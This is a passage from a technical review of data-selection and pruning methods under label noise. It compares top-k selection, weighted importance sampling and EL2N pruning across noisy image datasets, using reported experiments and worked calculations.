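In practice nobody has a list of the wrong labels. If the error rate is around 10%, hand-checking 500 random examples estimates it to within one or two percentage points, but finds only about 50 wrong labels for estimating the ratio and the AUROC.

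Horváth and colleagues propose a check that needs no extra labels. It flags an example as mislabeled if every proxy gives the recorded label a probability below one half. In the CIFAR-10 test it flagged 23% of the data, close to the 25% that was actually mislabeled. Of the flagged examples, 88% were mislabeled (precision), and the check found 80% of all the wrong labels (recall).

The estimate of 23% was more accurate than the individual flags it was based on. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, point out that the flagged share always equals the error rate times recall divided by precision. Here that is 25% × 0.80/0.88, or about 23%, because the missed errors largely cancelled out the false alarms.

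For the loss of one proxy, the flagged examples gave a ratio of 3.23 and an AUROC of 0.977, compared with true values of 2.86 and 0.929. With these estimates and the 23%, the formulas predict that wrong labels get 70% of visits and make up between 70% and 92% of the top quarter. With the true list, the visit share is 67%, and the observed share in the top quarter was 77%. These predictions are accurate enough to decide against using the loss as a score.

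However, the check is partly circular, because it picks out examples by their high loss and step 3 then measures how high their loss is. A loss-based score will almost always get an AUROC near 1, even on a dataset without label errors. For scores designed to be low on examples that every proxy finds hard, the estimated AUROC is too low, which makes them look safer than they are. One such score had an estimated AUROC of 0.17 and a true one of 0.25. Only the estimate fell below 0.1875, the level that guarantees that a selected quarter of the data has no higher a share of wrong labels than a random quarter. Horváth and colleagues therefore trust the check to rank scores but not to give their absolute AUROCs.

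The timing of the proxies matters even more. In a simpler check of the same kind, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model and counted how often its predictions differed from the recorded labels.

| Labels | True error rate | Disagreement after 2 epochs | Disagreement after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
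| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100N, human labels | 41.3% | 42.0% | 0.0% |

After 40 epochs the model had memorised the wrong labels, so a dataset with 41% errors appeared to have none. After two epochs the estimated number of wrong labels was accurate on CIFAR-10, but on the original CIFAR-100 labels the method flagged 8.8% of the examples because the model had not yet learnt every class. On CIFAR-10H, another set of human labels, the model's predictions differed from 27% of the labels when only 5.2% were wrong. Requiring several proxies to agree, as Horváth and colleagues do, should remove some of these false positives, but not those on examples that all small models learn slowly.

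Measuring the scores late in a proxy model's training also makes them look safer than they will be. On the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.980 for the loss after two epochs and 0.757 after 40. The second value is below the threshold for keeping a quarter of the data. Someone who measured 0.757 and then selected by a new model's early losses would get far more wrong labels than they had calculated.

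A training accuracy near 100% on the recorded labels is a simple sign that proxies have trained for too long. Horváth and colleagues also suggest comparing scores across epochs, using the variance of each example's loss rank between proxies. Once memorisation starts, scores from late epochs resemble each other but not those from earlier epochs. In one run with eight proxies, the scores of wrongly labelled examples at epoch 80 and epoch 100 had a correlation of 0.90, but their correlation with scores from epochs 10 to 50 was at most 0.10. With three proxies, even scores from the early epochs correlated only weakly, at 0.13 to 0.32, so the pattern is harder to see.

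Better timing does not help with ambiguous inputs. If careful annotators would split 40%, 35% and 25% between three classes, a proxy that predicts exactly this split gives every label a probability below one half, so the check always flags the example. Class confusion can make the check flag the correct labels instead of the wrong ones, because when more than half of one class has the same wrong label, the proxies learn that label.

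Li and colleagues' label-swap audit works with only a fully trained model. It records which parameters each example's gradient would change most, ignoring the gradient's size. It compares this pattern with the average pattern of each class, once under the recorded label and once under the most similar other class, and flags the example if the other class fits better. Memorising a label shrinks the gradient but largely preserves the pattern. On CIFAR-10 with 8% to 58% wrong labels, the number of examples flagged using a fully trained model was 54% to 96% of the number of wrong labels, and on average at least 93% of the flagged examples were mislabelled. The audit took 14 to 27 seconds on one GPU for 5,000 examples.

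The audit usually underestimates the error rate, sometimes by a lot. On CIFAR-100N it flagged 19% of the labels when 41% were wrong, because it mostly misses confusions between similar classes. On news articles with 37% wrong labels, it flagged about 1% with one language model. It can also overestimate the error rate. On a dataset of paired questions, one of five runs flagged 47% of the labels when 39% were wrong.

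## Selecting from data with randomly wrong labels

Randomly wrong labels have no pattern for a network to learn, so extra training on them mostly leads it to memorise them. In some experiments, selecting by loss or gradient norm left accuracy unchanged, while in others it brought accuracy close to that of random guessing. Much of the difference comes from how much of the data the method keeps and whether the examples it leaves out can be selected later.

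### The early experiments

In 2019, Jiang and colleagues tested Selective-Backprop on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing 1%, 10% or 20% of the training labels. The method trained on about a third of the examples per epoch. It learned faster than ordinary training in all three cases, and at 1% and 10% its final test accuracy was similar. At 20% it overfitted to the wrong labels and had a higher final test error than ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the method tolerates modest label error but works best on relatively clean data.

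When a third of the examples are kept, the worst-case formula implies that wrong labels make up 3%, 27% and 49% of the selected examples in the three runs. So the method may have nearly tripled the share of wrong labels in the middle run without visible harm.

In 2022, Mindermann and colleagues got a far worse result with top-k selection. They gave 10% of their CIFAR-10 training images random labels and, at each step, trained on the top tenth of a larger random batch.

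| Rule | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top-k by loss | 28% |
| Top-k by gradient norm | 23% |
| Weighted importance sampling by gradient norm | 84% |
| Uniform sampling | 85% |

Each large batch contained about as many mislabelled examples as the method selected, so every selected example could be mislabelled. Mindermann and colleagues found that the large majority of the selected examples were mislabelled. They designed their own score, which subtracts the loss of a reference model, to avoid this.

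Keeping the top tenth of examples often did badly on clean data too, so label noise was only part of the problem. One suggested reason is that an unusual photograph can have a high loss even when its label is correct, and learning it does little to help a model classify the typical photographs in a test set.

The weighted sampler used the same score as the second rule, but it drew examples at random and applied correcting weights. It ended 61 points higher. The two changes together prevent the collapse, but this comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

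### Pruning by EL2N

Most of the current evidence is from 2026. Horváth and colleagues found a similar collapse with pruning, and ran the same test on clean data. They trained a larger network on the quarter of photographs to which their three proxy models gave the highest EL2N. The network made four times as many passes through this subset as it would have made through the full dataset, which kept the number of updates the same.

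| Training labels | Random quarter | Quarter with the highest EL2N |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 87.8% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% randomly wrong | 81.8% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 63.1% | 30.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% randomly wrong | 54.8% | 7.4% |

Keeping only hard examples lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 32 points even with the original labels. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by only 4 points with the original labels but by 54 with random label errors, so the errors caused most of the drop there. Ranking examples by their mean loss rank gave almost the same accuracies with random label errors, 28.2% and 6.2%.

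The number of wrong labels cannot explain this on its own. If 10% of the labels are wrong and a quarter of the data is kept, wrong labels make up at most 40% of the subset. In the same study, a random quarter of a dataset with 40% wrong labels still gave 65.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the wrong labels in that dataset were on the photographs with the largest gradient norms.

Which photographs are mislabeled probably matters more. Mislabeled typical photographs get the highest scores, so pruning keeps them and drops typical photographs with correct labels. The network then trains on clear photographs of dogs that are almost all labeled as other classes.

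Another result from Horváth and colleagues fits this explanation. EL2N pruning reached 46.3% when they mislabelled the 10% of photographs with the largest gradient norms instead of a random 10%. The typical photographs kept their correct labels in that run, so they were left out of the subset rather than included with wrong labels. The subset may also have contained fewer wrong labels, since mislabelling an already hard photograph raises its score less.

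### What correcting weights do

Horváth and colleagues also tested weighted importance sampling by gradient norm. They trained a copy of the target network for 20 epochs on the noisy data, computed each example's exact gradient norm once, and used these fixed scores to train a new network on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs. The smoothing constant was 0.1.

The table gives test accuracy, the share of draws that went to wrong labels, and a lower limit on the average correcting weight over the dataset. The "best epoch" column shows uniform sampling stopped at the epoch with the highest test accuracy, which is somewhat optimistic because it uses the test set to choose when to stop.

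| Wrong labels | Uniform | Uniform, best epoch | Weighted gradient norm | Draws on wrong labels | Average weight, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 93.7% | 93.8% | 90.8% | – | – |
| 10%, random | 87.8% | 88.8% | 89.3% | 59% | 2.0 |
| 25%, random | 77.7% | 84.8% | 86.0% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10%, largest gradients | 86.6% | 86.9% | 10.0% | 72% | 2.9 |
| 25%, largest gradients | 74.9% | 81.6% | 10.0% | 83% | 3.5 |

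When labels were randomly wrong, the sampler beat uniform sampling even though it drew wrong labels far more often, 5.9 times as often at a 10% error rate. By the end of training, the network predicted fewer than 5% of the wrong labels it had trained on, compared with 60% under uniform sampling. At a 25% error rate, stopping training early under uniform sampling cuts the sampler's advantage from 8.3 points to 1.2, which is less than the spread between runs.

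The weighted sampler's average update is the same as under uniform sampling, so it is unclear why it does better. Horváth and colleagues have a different weighted sampler, which visits wrong labels rarely and gives them large weights. They hypothesise that it helps because a network memorises a label only after many repeated exposures, and the effect of rare exposures fades before it can add up. That cannot explain the gradient-norm sampler's result, because that sampler visits wrong labels more often than uniform sampling does. Perhaps its noisier updates make it harder for the network to fit any individual example exactly. The 2.9 points it lost on clean data are consistent with that, but nobody has tested the idea here.

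The collapse in the last two rows needs a different explanation from the collapse under top-k selection. A network that always predicts the same class gets exactly 10% accuracy on ten classes. Of three further runs with the 25% of errors on the largest gradients, two ended at chance and one reached 53.5%. On average these networks predicted only 9% of the wrong labels, about what guessing would give. So the two that ended at chance had failed to learn anything, including the wrong labels.

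The correcting weights are a likely cause. If a group makes up a share d of the data and gets a share v of the draws, its average weight is at least d/v. When 25% of the labels are wrong and the errors are on the largest gradients, correct labels are 75% of the data but get only 17% of the draws, so their average weight is at least 4.5. The average weight over all examples is at least 3.5.

Early in training, before gradient norms are related to the stored scores, the average squared length of one example's weighted gradient grows by about this factor. The largest learning rate at which a step reliably reduces the loss shrinks by the same factor. The variance theorem would rule out this increase if the scores came from the current model, but they came from another network that had already trained for 20 epochs, and they stayed fixed.

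Evidence from their other weighted sampler supports this reading. When they cut its smoothing constant from 0.1 to 0.03, the average weight rose from 2.8 to 4.5. One of three runs then collapsed in the first epoch, and a second reached only 59.5% accuracy. In other settings, the sampler sometimes collapsed even with the constant at 0.1, but warming up the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.1 over five epochs fixed the problem. They did not try the warm-up on the gradient-norm sampler, so its 10% accuracies may come from an unsuitable learning rate rather than an unavoidable problem with the method.

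The weights therefore don't steady the updates or recover the computation used on wrong labels. When 10% of the training labels are randomly wrong, a uniformly sampled batch of 128 has about 115 correct labels, while this sampler's batches had about 52. It used the other 76 or so backward passes on wrong labels, whose gradients the weights then shrank.

### Repeated selection

A method that rescores examples during training can repeatedly select the same wrongly labelled ones. Suppose the network has learnt what dogs look like, and one photograph of a dog is labelled "lorry". Its loss is high, so the method trains on it. That update pushes the network towards "lorry" for this photograph, but updates from other dog photographs push it back towards "dog". The loss is still high at the next scoring, so the method selects the photograph again. Correctly labelled dogs drop out of the top ranks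 once the network learns them, so wrongly labelled examples can make up more of the selection.

Memorisation may only pause the loop. Once the network has memorised the label "lorry", the photograph's loss falls and the method skips it, but the method selects it again if the loss later rises.

Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, write down what repetition does to the average update. Let π_i be the long-run fraction of epochs in which the method selects example i, K the number of examples it selects per epoch, and g_i the example's gradient. If the updates have no correcting weights, then

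average update = Σ (π_i / K) · g_i

while training on all N examples gives each one the weight 1/N. Take 100 examples with ten wrong labels, and a method that keeps the 20 with the highest loss. If the wrong labels always rank at the top, each has π = 1 and a weight of 1/20, five times its normal weight. Together they supply half of the update. The other ten places go to the 90 correct examples, each of which gets a turn about once in nine epochs.

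How strong this effect can be depends on the fraction of the data that a method keeps. Each example can be selected at most once per epoch, so a method that keeps a fraction α of the data can select an example at most 1/α times as often as random selection would. The limit is 2 for keeping half the data, 4 for a quarter and 10 for a tenth.

Zhou and colleagues looked for this concentration in CIFAR-100 training with 20% random label noise by counting how often each example entered training. Under selection by loss, a small group of examples accounted for a disproportionate share of the training, while their own method spread training much more evenly. They attribute the concentration to noisy examples whose loss stays high. This is a reasonable inference given how loss behaves on wrong labels, but the counts are not split by whether the label is correct.

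Their method scores images by features computed before training instead of by loss, and subtracts a penalty of λ·ln(1 + u) from the score of an example already selected u times. They prove that the penalty eventually pushes any overused example down the ranking, but how soon depends on the gap between scores. With their default λ of 0.2, the penalty closes a gap of 0.2 after two selections. A gap of 1, the largest possible if the combined scores run from 0 to 1, takes 148 selections, which is most of a 200-epoch run.

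The accuracy results are less clear than the usage curves. On noisy CIFAR-100, their method reached 60.3% with 20% of the data selected per epoch and 60.9% with 30%. InfoBatch, which skips some low-loss examples and rescales gradients to compensate, reached 54.5% and 55.7%. But noise reduced their method's accuracy more, by 4.0 and 14.8 points from its clean-data result, compared with 2.4 and 8.1 points for InfoBatch. Their standard procedure also trains on the full dataset for the last 15% of epochs, which would bring back every wrong label late in training, when networks tend to memorise them. The noise comparison has no random-selection baseline, so it is unclear how much accuracy came from breaking the loop.

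### A claim that high-loss selection survives noise

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make the opposite claim. Their method, CreDRO, trains several networks and measures uncertainty by their disagreement. Each network trains on a different share of every batch, from the highest-loss half to the whole batch, without corrective weights. With five networks and batches of 128, the networks train on the 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 highest-loss examples.

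The CreDRO paper tests its method on CIFAR-10 with 10% and 20% random label noise, mainly by checking whether the networks are more uncertain about images from other datasets. CreDRO beat an ordinary ensemble on this test at both noise levels. At 20% noise, for example, it was more uncertain about a street-number image from SVHN than about a CIFAR-10 image 88.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the ensemble. The paper attributes this robustness to the erratic losses of wrongly labelled examples, which make them unlikely to "dominate this selection consistently across epochs", while rare but correctly labelled examples have steadily high losses.

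The individual networks' accuracy on the clean CIFAR-10 test set is more useful for judging whether wrong labels harm what they learn about familiar images than a test on unfamiliar images, which cannot settle the question. The table compares this accuracy with that of a control that upweights randomly chosen examples instead of high-loss ones.

| Network | Share of each batch kept by CreDRO | 10% noise: CreDRO | 10% noise: random control | 20% noise: CreDRO | 20% noise: random control |
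|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90.4% | 88.8% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 90.4% | 89.2% | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 90.1% | 89.9% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 90.2% | 90.4% | 83.8% | 84.1% |

At 20% noise, the network trained on the highest-loss half did 1.6 points better than the one trained on everything, which is evidence against the view that selecting by high loss always fails under random noise. Comparisons with other methods are harder to interpret. On clean data, the CreDRO network that used every example reached 95.6%, about 1.4 points above the members of an ordinary ensemble, although the two should train in the same way. Some other difference between the runs must explain this gap, which is as large as most of the gains under noise.

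The evidence for the explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the result. Accuracy and uncertainty scores do not show which examples the networks selected, and other evidence suggests that examples with wrong labels are among those that score high most consistently until the network memorises them. In the tests of Horváth and colleagues, averaging the losses of several proxies made wrong labels easier to detect, which would not happen if the losses on those examples were erratic. The usage curves of Zhou and colleagues also suggest the opposite of what the explanation claims.

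Differences in setup can account for the conflicting reports without that explanation. The next table gives the share of wrong labels each method would select if every wrong label had a higher loss or score than every correct one.

| Method | Wrong labels in the data | Share kept | Wrong share of selected examples, worst case | Accuracy | Accuracy of the comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
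| CreDRO, network 1 | 20% | 50% of each batch | 40% | 85.4% | 83.8% (its own network 5) |
| Selective-Backprop | 10% | about 33% | 27% | similar to the comparison run | ordinary training |
| Selective-Backprop | 20% | about 33% | 49% | lower than the comparison run | ordinary training |
| EL2N pruning | 10% | 25%, chosen once | 40% | 27.5% | 81.8% (random quarter) |
| Top-k by loss | 10% | 10% of each batch | 100% | 28% | 85% (uniform) |

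Compared with random selection, CreDRO's most selective network could select wrong labels at most twice as often, and top-k selection in the experiment by Mindermann and colleagues could select them up to ten times as often.

EL2N pruning has the same worst-case share of wrong labels as CreDRO but gives a far worse result. Its subset never changes, so the typical, correctly labeled photographs it removes never return. CreDRO selects again in every batch, and even in the worst case 38 of the 64 examples it keeps have correct labels. If the network starts to misclassify typical photographs of dogs, their losses rise and they re-enter training.

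A selection method can match uniform sampling and still learn many wrong labels, because networks trained to the end memorise wrong labels under uniform sampling too. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, this memorisation lowers the accuracy of uniform sampling by about ten points.

### Choosing between the three rules

*Top-k selection* is safest when it keeps a large share of the data, but then it saves little computation. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of computation and a backward pass takes two, so ordinary training uses three units per example. Scoring every example and training on half of them uses 2.5 units, or 2 if the program reuses the scoring pass, which saves between a sixth and a third. Keeping a tenth reduces computation to 1.3 units or less, but at a 10% error rate the batches could then consist entirely of wrong labels. If the error rate is anywhere near the share kept, top-k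 selection by loss or gradient norm is a bad choice.

Sampling without correcting weights reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 10% wrong labels and a tenth of the data kept, the worst-case share of wrong labels in the selected data is 65% under Selective-Backprop's rule and 100% under top-k selection. When the two rules keep a quarter or more of the data, their worst cases are much closer, so sampling offers little protection. The direct evidence on accuracy is also old, and is mainly the 2019 result, which was reassuring at 10% noise and unfavourable at 20%.

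*Weighted importance sampling* is the best choice of the three for random label noise, because its weights stop wrong labels from gaining influence. It should use some smoothing, a learning-rate warm-up and, if possible, current scores. None of the experiments above ran the same sampler with and without its weights on the same noisy data, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the weights alone.

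Its advantage over uniform sampling is much less certain. Mindermann and colleagues found it one point worse at 10% noise. Horváth and colleagues found it 1.5 points better at the same noise rate but 2.9 points worse on clean data. Their sampler used as many training steps as uniform sampling, so those gains were in accuracy at equal training length, and the scoring took extra computation. If the errors might be concentrated on examples with large gradients, or if nobody has checked, uniform sampling with early stopping is the safer default.

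## Selecting from data with confusable classes or ambiguous inputs

With class confusion or ambiguous inputs, unlike with random errors, many other examples support the unexpected label. The network gives that label some probability, which keeps the loss on these examples moderate but also raises the loss on correctly labelled examples of the same class.

Suppose a class makes up a tenth of the dataset and labellers give 40% of its examples the name of a similar class, so that 4% of the data is wrongly labelled. A model that has learnt the confusion exactly has the losses calculated earlier, 0.92 on the wrong labels and 0.51 on the class's correct ones. If its loss is about 0.05 on everything else, sampling in proportion to loss takes 60% of its draws from this class, 33% with wrong labels and 27% with correct ones. If the same number of errors were random, with a loss of 3.7 each, they would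 make up about 75% of the draws. Sampling by loss therefore amplifies wrong labels less when they come from class confusion than when they are random, but it also draws the confused class's correct labels more often, and the loss separates wrong labels from correct ones less well.

### An input that labellers split 70 to 30

Selection can also change what the model predicts for an ambiguous input. The figures below come from a calculation, not an experiment.

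Suppose a group of inputs, such as hastily written digits that could be a 1 or a 7, are so alike that the model makes the same prediction for all of them. Labellers give each input one label, A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. The model gives A probability p and B probability 1 − p. By the gradient formula, an example labelled A pushes p up with strength 1 − p, and one labelled B pushes it down with strength p. Training settles where the total upward and downward pushes are equal.

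Under uniform sampling, the balance is 0.7(1 − p) = 0.3p, so p = 0.70, the labellers' own split.

Sampling by gradient norm without correcting weights multiplies each push by the example's chance of selection. That chance is itself proportional to 1 − p for label A and to p for label B, so each term appears squared:

0.7(1 − p)² = 0.3p²

The odds p/(1 − p) are then the square root of 0.7/0.3, or 1.53, so p = 0.60. Sampling by loss multiplies the pushes by −ln p and −ln(1 − p) instead. Solving the resulting equation numerically gives p = 0.59.

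| Rule | Where the pushes balance | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.7(1 − p) = 0.3p | 0.70 |
| Gradient norm, no weights | 0.7(1 − p)² = 0.3p² | 0.60 |
| Loss, no weights | 0.7(1 − p)(−ln p) = 0.3p(−ln(1 − p)) | 0.59 |
| Top-k, small selection | the selected label switches at p = 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Gradient norm or loss, with weights | 0.7(1 − p) = 0.3p | 0.70 |

Top-k selection has the largest effect. While p is above 0.5, the examples with label B have the higher loss and are selected first. If the rule selects fewer examples than there are with label B, every selected example pushes p down. Once p drops below 0.5, the examples with label A have the higher loss and push it back up, so p hovers around 0.50. This continues for selections of up to 60% of the group, twice the minority share. Above that, p rises again, and keeping 80% gives 0.625.

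In a mixed batch, the rule ranks the group's examples together with other inputs, and the result depends on the lowest loss it selects. If that cut-off is below 0.36, the loss of label A at p = 0.70, the rule selects the whole group and p stays at 0.70. With a higher cut-off, p ends up between 0.50 and 0.70.

Correcting weights restore 0.70 because they cancel the extra factor in each push.

The distortion is larger for inputs on which labellers mostly agree. If only 10% of labellers choose B, the model should give A a probability of 0.90, but that probability settles at 0.75 under uncorrected sampling by gradient norm and 0.71 under uncorrected sampling by loss. The predicted class is still A. However, the distortion harms anything that relies on the probability itself, such as a program that passes uncertain cases to a person. Top-k selection with a small k makes even the predicted class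 close to random.

The calculation assumes a small learning rate, current scores, and a model that can change its prediction for this group without affecting other inputs. It also assumes that the model cannot treat inputs within the group differently. Large networks eventually violate this last assumption by memorising each label, so p moves towards 1 on examples labelled A and towards 0 on those labelled B.

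Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) gave another way to see why the weights matter. In *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, they proved that training on unevenly sampled data gives the same average update as training on evenly sampled data with a different loss function. Sampling in proportion to the loss, for instance, amounts to minimising half the square of the loss. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a store of its own past experience and often replays the entries with the largest errors. They showed that with a squared-error loss, this replay can favour outliers over the average outcome. On a standard benchmark, they replaced uneven sampling with uniform sampling and an adjusted loss without hurting performance. Some of the benefit of favouring hard examples may therefore come from changing what the model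 learns, which is an error on ambiguous inputs.

Pruning can do worse than any of these rules because nothing corrects its selection once the main run starts. A proxy that predicts 0.70 for A has a loss of 1.20 on label B and 0.36 on label A, so pruning by loss keeps the examples labeled B first. If pruning keeps half of the group, 60% of the remaining labels are B, and a new model trained on this subset gives A a probability of 0.40 and answers B. If pruning keeps 30% of the group or less, only B labels remain.

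### Half-flipped classes and ambiguous digits

Suppose half of all handwritten 2s are labelled 5. A model that doesn't memorise individual images does best by giving each of the two labels a probability of 0.50. Every 2 then has a loss of 0.69 and an EL2N of 0.71, whether its label is right or wrong. Training lowers the loss on the other digits towards zero but can't do the same for the 2s, so they stay near the top of the ranking and keep being selected.

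If four of the ten classes have half their labels flipped, 20% of all labels are wrong. Once the model has learnt the other six classes, a rule that keeps the top tenth of the data takes all its examples from the four flipped classes, so the share of wrong labels rises to 50%. The AUROC check would not have detected this. Wrong labels outrank every correct label in the six clean classes but only tie with those in the flipped classes, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. When a rule keeps a tenth of the data, only an AUROC above 0.91 guarantees that the share of wrong labels rises.

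Top-k selection also makes training on such a class less stable. If the probability of "2" drifts to 0.52, the images labeled 5 have slightly higher loss, so a small selection contains only those images. Each pushes the probability down with strength 0.52. Under uniform sampling, the images labeled 2 would push the other way and leave a net push of only 0.02. The selected batch therefore moves the probability 26 times as far as a uniform batch would, probably past 0.50, and the next batch pushes it back.

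In 2022, Mindermann and colleagues tested data with confusable classes and data with ambiguous inputs, using QMNIST, an extended version of MNIST with very few label errors. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on the top 32 of every 320 digits, ranked by loss or by gradient norm. Both rules sped up training on the clean MNIST training set.

To test class confusion, Mindermann and colleagues used a method from Rolnick and colleagues. They took the four classes that a trained model confused most often and flipped their labels with 50% probability, for example from 2 to 5. To test ambiguous inputs, they trained on AmbiguousMNIST, a set of 60,000 generated digits that each have more than one plausible label. Selection by loss and by gradient norm lost its advantage in both tests, and Mindermann and colleagues describe the drops in accuracy as severe.

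These results are training curves over three runs, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Flipping the labels of exactly half of a class is an extreme case, because the training data then give no reason to prefer the right label to the wrong one, whatever the selection method. The ambiguous digits are a fairer test, because nobody changed their labels to make selection fail.

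### Labels from the web and from people

Real datasets mix random labeling errors, confusion between similar classes and ambiguous inputs. Clothing-1M has over a million photographs of clothes in 14 classes, with labels from the web. Mindermann and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on it for up to 50 epochs. The selection rules again chose a tenth of each large batch.

| Rule | Epochs to reach 60% | Epochs to reach 69% | Final accuracy |
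|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k by loss | 8 | never | 65% |
| Top-k by gradient norm | 13 | never | 64% |
| Weighted importance sampling by gradient norm | 2 | 9 | 70% |
| Uniform sampling | 2 | 30 | 70% |

On Clothing-1M, top-k selection lowered accuracy by five or six points, much less than on CIFAR-10 with 10% random errors, although Clothing-1M has far more wrong labels. Plausible errors with moderate losses would explain part of the smaller drop, but so would the pretrained network, which could recognise objects before it was trained on these labels.

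The weighted sampler needed less than a third as many epochs as uniform sampling to reach 69% accuracy, the best result for correcting weights on natural noise in these experiments. But the epoch count excludes the computation spent on scoring, and the two samplers ended at the same accuracy. Selecting by the paper's own score, the reducible holdout loss, reached 72%.

Another baseline selected photographs before training by how uncertain a proxy model's predictions were. This score does not use the recorded label, so it cannot favour wrong labels directly, but it favours inputs that look ambiguous. The baseline ended at 55% accuracy, 15 points below uniform sampling. Removing data before training also lowers accuracy, so ambiguity does not explain the whole gap.

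Horváth and colleagues tested EL2N pruning on the human labels of CIFAR-10N, with the same procedure as in their experiments on random errors.

| Human labels | Wrong labels in the data | Random quarter | Quarter with the highest EL2N | Wrong labels in that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9% | 83.4% | 48.0% | 31% |
| Worst | 40% | 62.3% | 5.4% | 92% |

The same method had reached 27.5% with 10% random errors, so human errors at a similar rate did less harm. One would expect this if people mostly mislabel photographs that were already hard.

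The 5.4% accuracy is below the 10% that guessing would give. A network trained on random labels would score near chance, so this one must have learnt something systematically wrong. Horváth and colleagues attribute this to consistent human confusion between classes, which dominates the subset. As in the pruning case from the 70/30 calculation, EL2N keeps the labels that contradict the majority, and the new network learns to predict them.

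Under uniform sampling, the network memorised the "worst" labels much as it had memorised random errors. By the end of training it predicted 86% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy had fallen to 63.7% from 77.0% at its best epoch.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond Loss Values*, 2026) have since tested pruning on more kinds of confusion. For CIFAR-100, they moved 20% or 40% of the labels to another class in the same group of similar classes. They also used human labels for both CIFAR datasets. The table gives their accuracies for training on half of the data, chosen once, and on all of it.

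| Labels | Wrong labels | All data | Random half | Largest gradient norms | Smallest losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, original | none added | 78.2% | 72.1% | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | 20% | 72.4% | 65.3% | 36.6% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | 40% | 63.3% | 54.6% | 18.2% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100N, human | 40% | 56.1% | 51.8% | 25.8% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | none added | 95.6% | 93.3% | 91.2% | 84.1% |
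| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 90.7% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40% | 78.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 78.0% |

Pruning by gradient norm did worse than random pruning in every row, and the gap on CIFAR-100 grew from 8 to 36 points as the confusion increased. So this kind of selection is still unsafe when classes are confusable, even though a wrong label within a group of similar classes stands out less than a random one.

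Methods that reselect examples every epoch were much less sensitive. On CIFAR-100 with 40% confusion, InfoBatch, which rescales gradients, reached 65.2% accuracy while skipping half the data. Skipping a random half each epoch reached 64.8%, and training on everything reached 63.3%. This matches the 70/30 calculation, which predicts that a sampler with correcting weights should neither gain nor lose much from ambiguous or confused labels. Both methods may have slightly outperformed full training because the network had less opportunity to memorise.

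Some of Qin and colleagues' other synthetic results are hard to interpret. They describe their "symmetric" noise as moving labels from each class to the next one in the list, but ordinary training still reached 65.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise. If most photographs in every class had carried the same wrong label, the network would have learnt that label instead. The symmetric-noise results probably reflect a different kind of noise, so they should not count as evidence on class confusion.

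Food-101 is closer to real ambiguity. It has photographs of 101 dishes, some hard to tell apart, and Horváth and colleagues describe its labels as ambiguous rather than contradictory. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on half of the photographs. Accuracy was 82.7% with a random half and 74.2% with the half with the highest EL2N. Selecting by their rank-variance scores, which favour examples on which several proxies disagree, gave accuracy within 1.3 points of random pruning.

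To see what each method had kept, Horváth and colleagues trained a network on the hand-cleaned test photographs and compared its predictions with the training labels. They differed for 25% of the whole training set and 44% of the EL2N half. Horváth and colleagues point out that most of these disagreements are the network's own mistakes, so the 44% only shows that EL2N collected photographs that are hard to classify. Ambiguity alone can't explain the 8.4 points, since EL2N pruning also lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the original labels. When they mislabelled another 25% of the photographs, choosing those with the largest gradient norms, accuracy fell to 35.5% with EL2N pruning but only to 70.7% with random pruning.

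### Should ambiguous examples stay in the data?

If selecting hard examples fails on such data, one could drop them instead. How well this works depends on how many labels are wrong.

In the table from Qin and colleagues, keeping the half of the examples with the smallest losses beat random pruning by 4 to 6 points when 40% of the labels were wrong. The two methods were about equal at 20% confusion. Keeping the smallest losses was 4 to 5 points worse than random pruning on the majority-vote labels, 9% of which are wrong. On the original labels, it was 6 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 9 points worse on CIFAR-10.

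Horváth and colleagues also got mixed results, using a score that favours examples whose recorded label the network ranked well above the other labels throughout training. On the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N, the score selected a quarter of the data with essentially no wrong labels, but training on it gave 78.2% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a random quarter in which 9% of the labels were wrong. On the "worst" labels, the score gave 76.9% and random selection 62.3%. On Food-101, where half of the photographs were kept, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with random pruning.

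When label errors are rare, the hard examples therefore help training more than the errors among them hurt it. At an error rate of 40%, the harm is clearly greater than the benefit. The two probably balance at some rate in between, which will depend on the dataset and on how much of the data the method keeps. Freese and Theunissen found that on clean data, random selection beat all their scoring methods when they pruned most heavily, which suggests that a small subset needs a mixture of easy and hard examples.

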